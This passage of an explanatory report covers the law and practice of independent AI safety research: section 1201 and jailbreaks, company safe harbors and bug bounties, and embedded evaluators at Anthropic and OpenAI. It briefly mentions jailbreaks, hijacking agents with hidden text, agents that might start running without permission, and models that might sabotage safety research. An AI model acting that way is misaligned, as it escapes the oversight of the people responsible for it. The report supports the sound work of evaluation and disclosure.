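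The Office called the research valuable and thought it probably didn't infringe copyright. It advised against the exemption because it doubted that section 1201 was what stood in researchers' way. It considered three barriers:

- **Accounts.** A banned user who opens a new account still logs in with valid credentials. Most district courts that have considered the question have held that this is not circumvention.
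- **Rate limits**, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. Researchers often deal with these by waiting longer between requests, which the Office considered closer to obeying the limit than to breaking it.
- **Safety filters and training.** The system processes a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other prompt, and the prompt does not appear to disable anything.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Office must consult, agreed about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about some jailbreaks. It thought that tricking a model into revealing its hidden system prompt would count as circumvention. It supported an exemption and gave weight to researchers' statements that the law was discouraging them.

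The Office wanted specific examples of research that section 1201 had stopped, and found none in the safe harbor paper. The paper had noted that OpenAI, defending itself against a *New York Times* copyright lawsuit, accused the newspaper of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence. The Office found the accusation vague and saw no clear link to section 1201.

The refusal partly helped researchers, because it put on record the Office's opinion that section 1201 probably doesn't cover most of what they do. The Office worried that an exemption would wrongly suggest that it did. But a court could disagree, and the decision did nothing about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or companies' terms of service. The decision also strengthened the case for a technical safe harbor, since the Office concluded that the real obstacle was the companies' control over their own services. In the final rule (Federal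 Register, 2024), the Librarian urged Congress to consider the issue. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

### What companies protect

In January 2024, after reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the exact scope was unclear. The authors published an open letter alongside the paper, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed it, according to Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

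By that 2025 brief, a year after the letter, no major developer offered comprehensive protection. The brief describes the following policies on research beyond ordinary security bugs:

| Company | Position in February 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safe harbor for "model issues research" and, in limited cases, academic safety research |
| Anthropic | Rewards for new, universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity |
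| Cohere | Permission for stress tests and attacks if the researcher discloses the results, but no explicit legal promise |
| Google | Legal protection for security research only |
| Meta | Legal protection for security research only, with Meta the sole judge of good faith |

Neither the brief nor the original paper assessed xAI. Klyman and colleagues argue that if companies won't adopt safe harbors voluntarily, lawmakers should require them, as the EU already does for some research on social media.

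In March 2025 Longpre and a larger group followed up with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, on what happens after someone finds a flaw. They proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company disclosure programmes that cover more than security and include a legal safe harbor, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone a flaw might affect. Sharing reports matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

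OpenAI has since paid for more kinds of safety research without opening up jailbreak testing in general. For example, the public bounty programme that OpenAI (2026) launched in March rewards ways to hijack someone's AI agent with hidden text that work at least half the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, and the announcement contains no promise about lawsuits or suspensions.

People who look for jailbreaks can apply to private programmes instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 for the first prompt that would get the model to answer all five of the programme's biosafety questions. OpenAI chose the participants, and a confidentiality agreement covered all their prompts and findings. The safe harbor proposal is for people the company hasn't chosen, and would normally let them publish after about 90 days.

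In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, published the closest thing to an industry standard, its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. Organisations that adopt it promise not to sue or report good-faith researchers, even for bypassing technical protections. They also exempt the research from conflicting terms of service and, if someone else sues a researcher, help to show that the researcher acted in good faith if asked. The statement covers research into any "unintended outcome", so it covers much more than security.

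The statement provides most of the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but little of the technical one. It exempts research from the terms, which removes one reason to suspend an account, but it doesn't let researchers appeal a suspension or require companies to restore access. It also binds only organisations that adopt it. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but customers decide separately whether to adopt the AI safe harbor.

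## Whether evaluators inside AI companies can be independent

Evaluators whom a company lets inside can learn far more than the outside researchers a safe harbor would protect, but they depend on the company's goodwill. The company chooses them, sets the terms, usually keeps the right to redact their public report, and can end their access. This can distort an evaluation even if everyone acts in good faith. Evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to drop criticisms they are unsure of, and the company has a reason to choose agreeable evaluators.

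In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial ties to AI companies, and for cooling-off periods before people move between an auditor and a company it audits. They also look for alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor, and for a body to oversee auditors. Their four "assurance levels" are meant to show how rigorous an audit was. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if it tries to deceive them. That level is probably some way off, since METR once wrote that its own reviews would not stand up to a developer who tried to game them.

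### The pledges of September 2026

The idea of embedding evaluators gained support during a debate about slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that outsiders must be able to verify any promise to slow down. He proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to evaluators such as METR, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models.

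On September 12 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Both companies also pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is weaker because a company could keep it without giving anyone employee-like access.

On September 18 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It has five conditions:

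- **Independence.** AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
- **Several evaluators.** Companies should embed more than one organisation, with different kinds of expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- **Openness.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should be time-limited and protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
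- **No retaliation.** Evaluators need protection from lawsuits, and funding that will continue if their findings are unflattering.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and should be able to talk to staff privately.

The signatories include people at METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who do this kind of work and would benefit from better terms. They want companies to standardise and enforce such conditions, and cite the AEF-1 standard for evaluators' terms as an example. Their examples of its early use come from the same three organisations and include a pilot that METR had run with four companies that spring.

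### Three arrangements

In the pilot, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each company on what it could disclose, and then wrote a public report that didn't need any company's approval. This was an improvement, since companies had previously required METR to submit some reports for approval.

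METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also describes the pilot's weaknesses. A company could leave the pilot silently until it had approved the release of any of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether any other company started and quit. Companies could also redact or anonymise any of their non-public information, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

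METR wrote that it relies on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected its judgement. It rarely contested redactions unless they seemed important, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Cutting weak claims is ordinary editing, but METR had an extra reason to cut unflattering ones, because they could strain its relationships with the companies. Omissions made for this reason will tend to favour the companies.

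METR has a more lasting position at Anthropic. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), in Japanese, gives the fullest account of the terms. Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It withholds the architecture because it fears accidental leaks to competitors, but will approve exceptions where the architecture matters to a risk. It also requires METR to keep the six separate from METR's other staff.

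Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. Those in the bottom tier get only the access a narrow investigation needs, and they need the company's approval to publish. Those in the upper two can publish without approval, and Anthropic can require redactions only in categories it has defined in advance. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far. However, Anthropic also decides what falls within those categories, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified and how much access it had, so outsiders would know about a dispute but have no way to settle it.

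OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the AI research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as promising access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo's agreement is the easiest to compare with the other two arrangements.

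| | METR's pilot with four companies | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Best internal models, raw chain of thought, non-public information about AI use | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, with a few exclusions | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Duration | February 16 to March 16, 2026 | Since October 2026; Amodei pledged "ongoing" access | Four months |
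| Control of the report | Companies could not veto the public report, but could leave silently beforehand | Anthropic cannot veto publication | Apollo publishes two reports, with limits on using what staff say |
| Redaction | Any non-public information about the company | Only categories defined in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls within them | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

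Under an attestation rule, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the report's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from a report based on one employee's mistake. But private conversations are most valuable when an employee knows something that no document records, and in those cases OpenAI decides whether it becomes public.

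Under another OpenAI agreement, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests that it values its independence, but its assessment is still closer to consultancy than to an audit.

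By the standard of the September letter, Anthropic has done better on depth of access and OpenAI on the number of evaluators. Anthropic is also working with other evaluators, but on more limited terms. For its trial review of Anthropic's February risk report, for instance, SecureBio received the unredacted report, 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 questions, but Anthropic could veto or redact the review.

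Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to reconcile with the letter. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate, and that in the long run funding should come from governments or a fund with several contributors. Since neither source exists yet, Anthropic pays Accenture directly. According to 春夏冬, each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. That looks very much like the "other significant commercial business" that the letter rules out.

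### What METR has criticised and what Anthropic has redacted

METR has publicly criticised Anthropic several times. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating research and development. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. METR thought the report didn't adequately support this conclusion, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic was expected to revise the report, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one so that readers could see its original objections.

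On October 20 METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, which covered misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but said this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. The unredacted report left METR more worried about models sabotaging safety research than the public version would have, which is a good argument for giving evaluators access. Anthropic had the right to veto this review or cut any part of it, because METR had agreed to the work before the new terms. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR said that its exchanges with the company had changed none of its conclusions. But a veto can still affect a review without being used, if evaluators soften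 their draft in advance.

Redaction was a much bigger problem in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

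The work had begun in August, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it announced in October. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers can still examine part of the case. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the published analysis, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gives 1.4.

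Much of the redacted material bears on whether the acceleration of AI R&D will continue. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on questions where other experts might well have disagreed with it.

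This falls short of what one METR researcher thinks evaluators should aim for. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues that outsiders should be able to read the evidence and form their own view, trusting evaluators only not to lie. Publishing the evidence also lets other scientists judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, but thinks METR came fairly close to this standard in its August investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

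Cotra also doubts that auditing is the right first step. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. On this view, evaluators should work more like scientists, testing hypotheses and producing new evidence, than like auditors checking a company's statements. If so, redacting evidence harms their work more than it would harm an ordinary audit, where a trustworthy yes or no might be enough.

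Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could increase the danger METR was studying. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. A subpoena would let someone other than METR check the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

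METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published at the same time, is better evidence of independence because it includes a finding that an evaluator trying only to please the company would be unlikely to publish. METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

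### Whether METR is too close to the companies

Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, mainly because of personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw, and suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly.

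METR says that it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't remove the tie. Part of the difficulty is that few people know how to evaluate the most advanced models, and many of them know each other. At an October conference, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that access isn't enough and that reviewers need expertise suited to the systems they assess. A stricter rule on social ties might exclude many of the people who have it. (Hugging Face is itself in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work.)

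METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept free model use, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Evaluators need to run the models they test, but METR also relies on this free use for its general research and engineering, so losing it would also harm that work.

Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation, which Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. METR's own list of supporters is broad and includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security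 Institute.

The complaint about staffing is easier to check. Gyges estimates that METR has about 35 employees, only a small fraction of whom work on evaluations, while Anthropic has thousands. METR's website lists 27 technical staff. Its assessment of Anthropic's research took two and a half full-time-equivalent staff about eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. That was enough to investigate one question in depth, but a team of six can't monitor everything a company of Anthropic's size does. Anthropic says it eventually wants several evaluators to have the same access as METR.

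Gyges's remaining objection is that Anthropic can expel METR. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't remove them. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, and the company's promise not to veto METR's findings answers part of the complaint. But Gyges had asked for enforceable powers beyond publication, and Anthropic describes the arrangement as voluntary. Expelling METR after such a public pledge would probably hurt the company's reputation, but no law would prevent it.

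The dispute at OpenAI is more about how much evaluators can see. Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators and credits OpenAI for acting voluntarily, but says the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it may still widen access. For now, evaluators get what OpenAI agrees each assessment needs, while employee-level access would let them find problems that nobody anticipated when writing the agreement.

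Governments could give evaluators money and legal powers that don't depend on the companies. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments might support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
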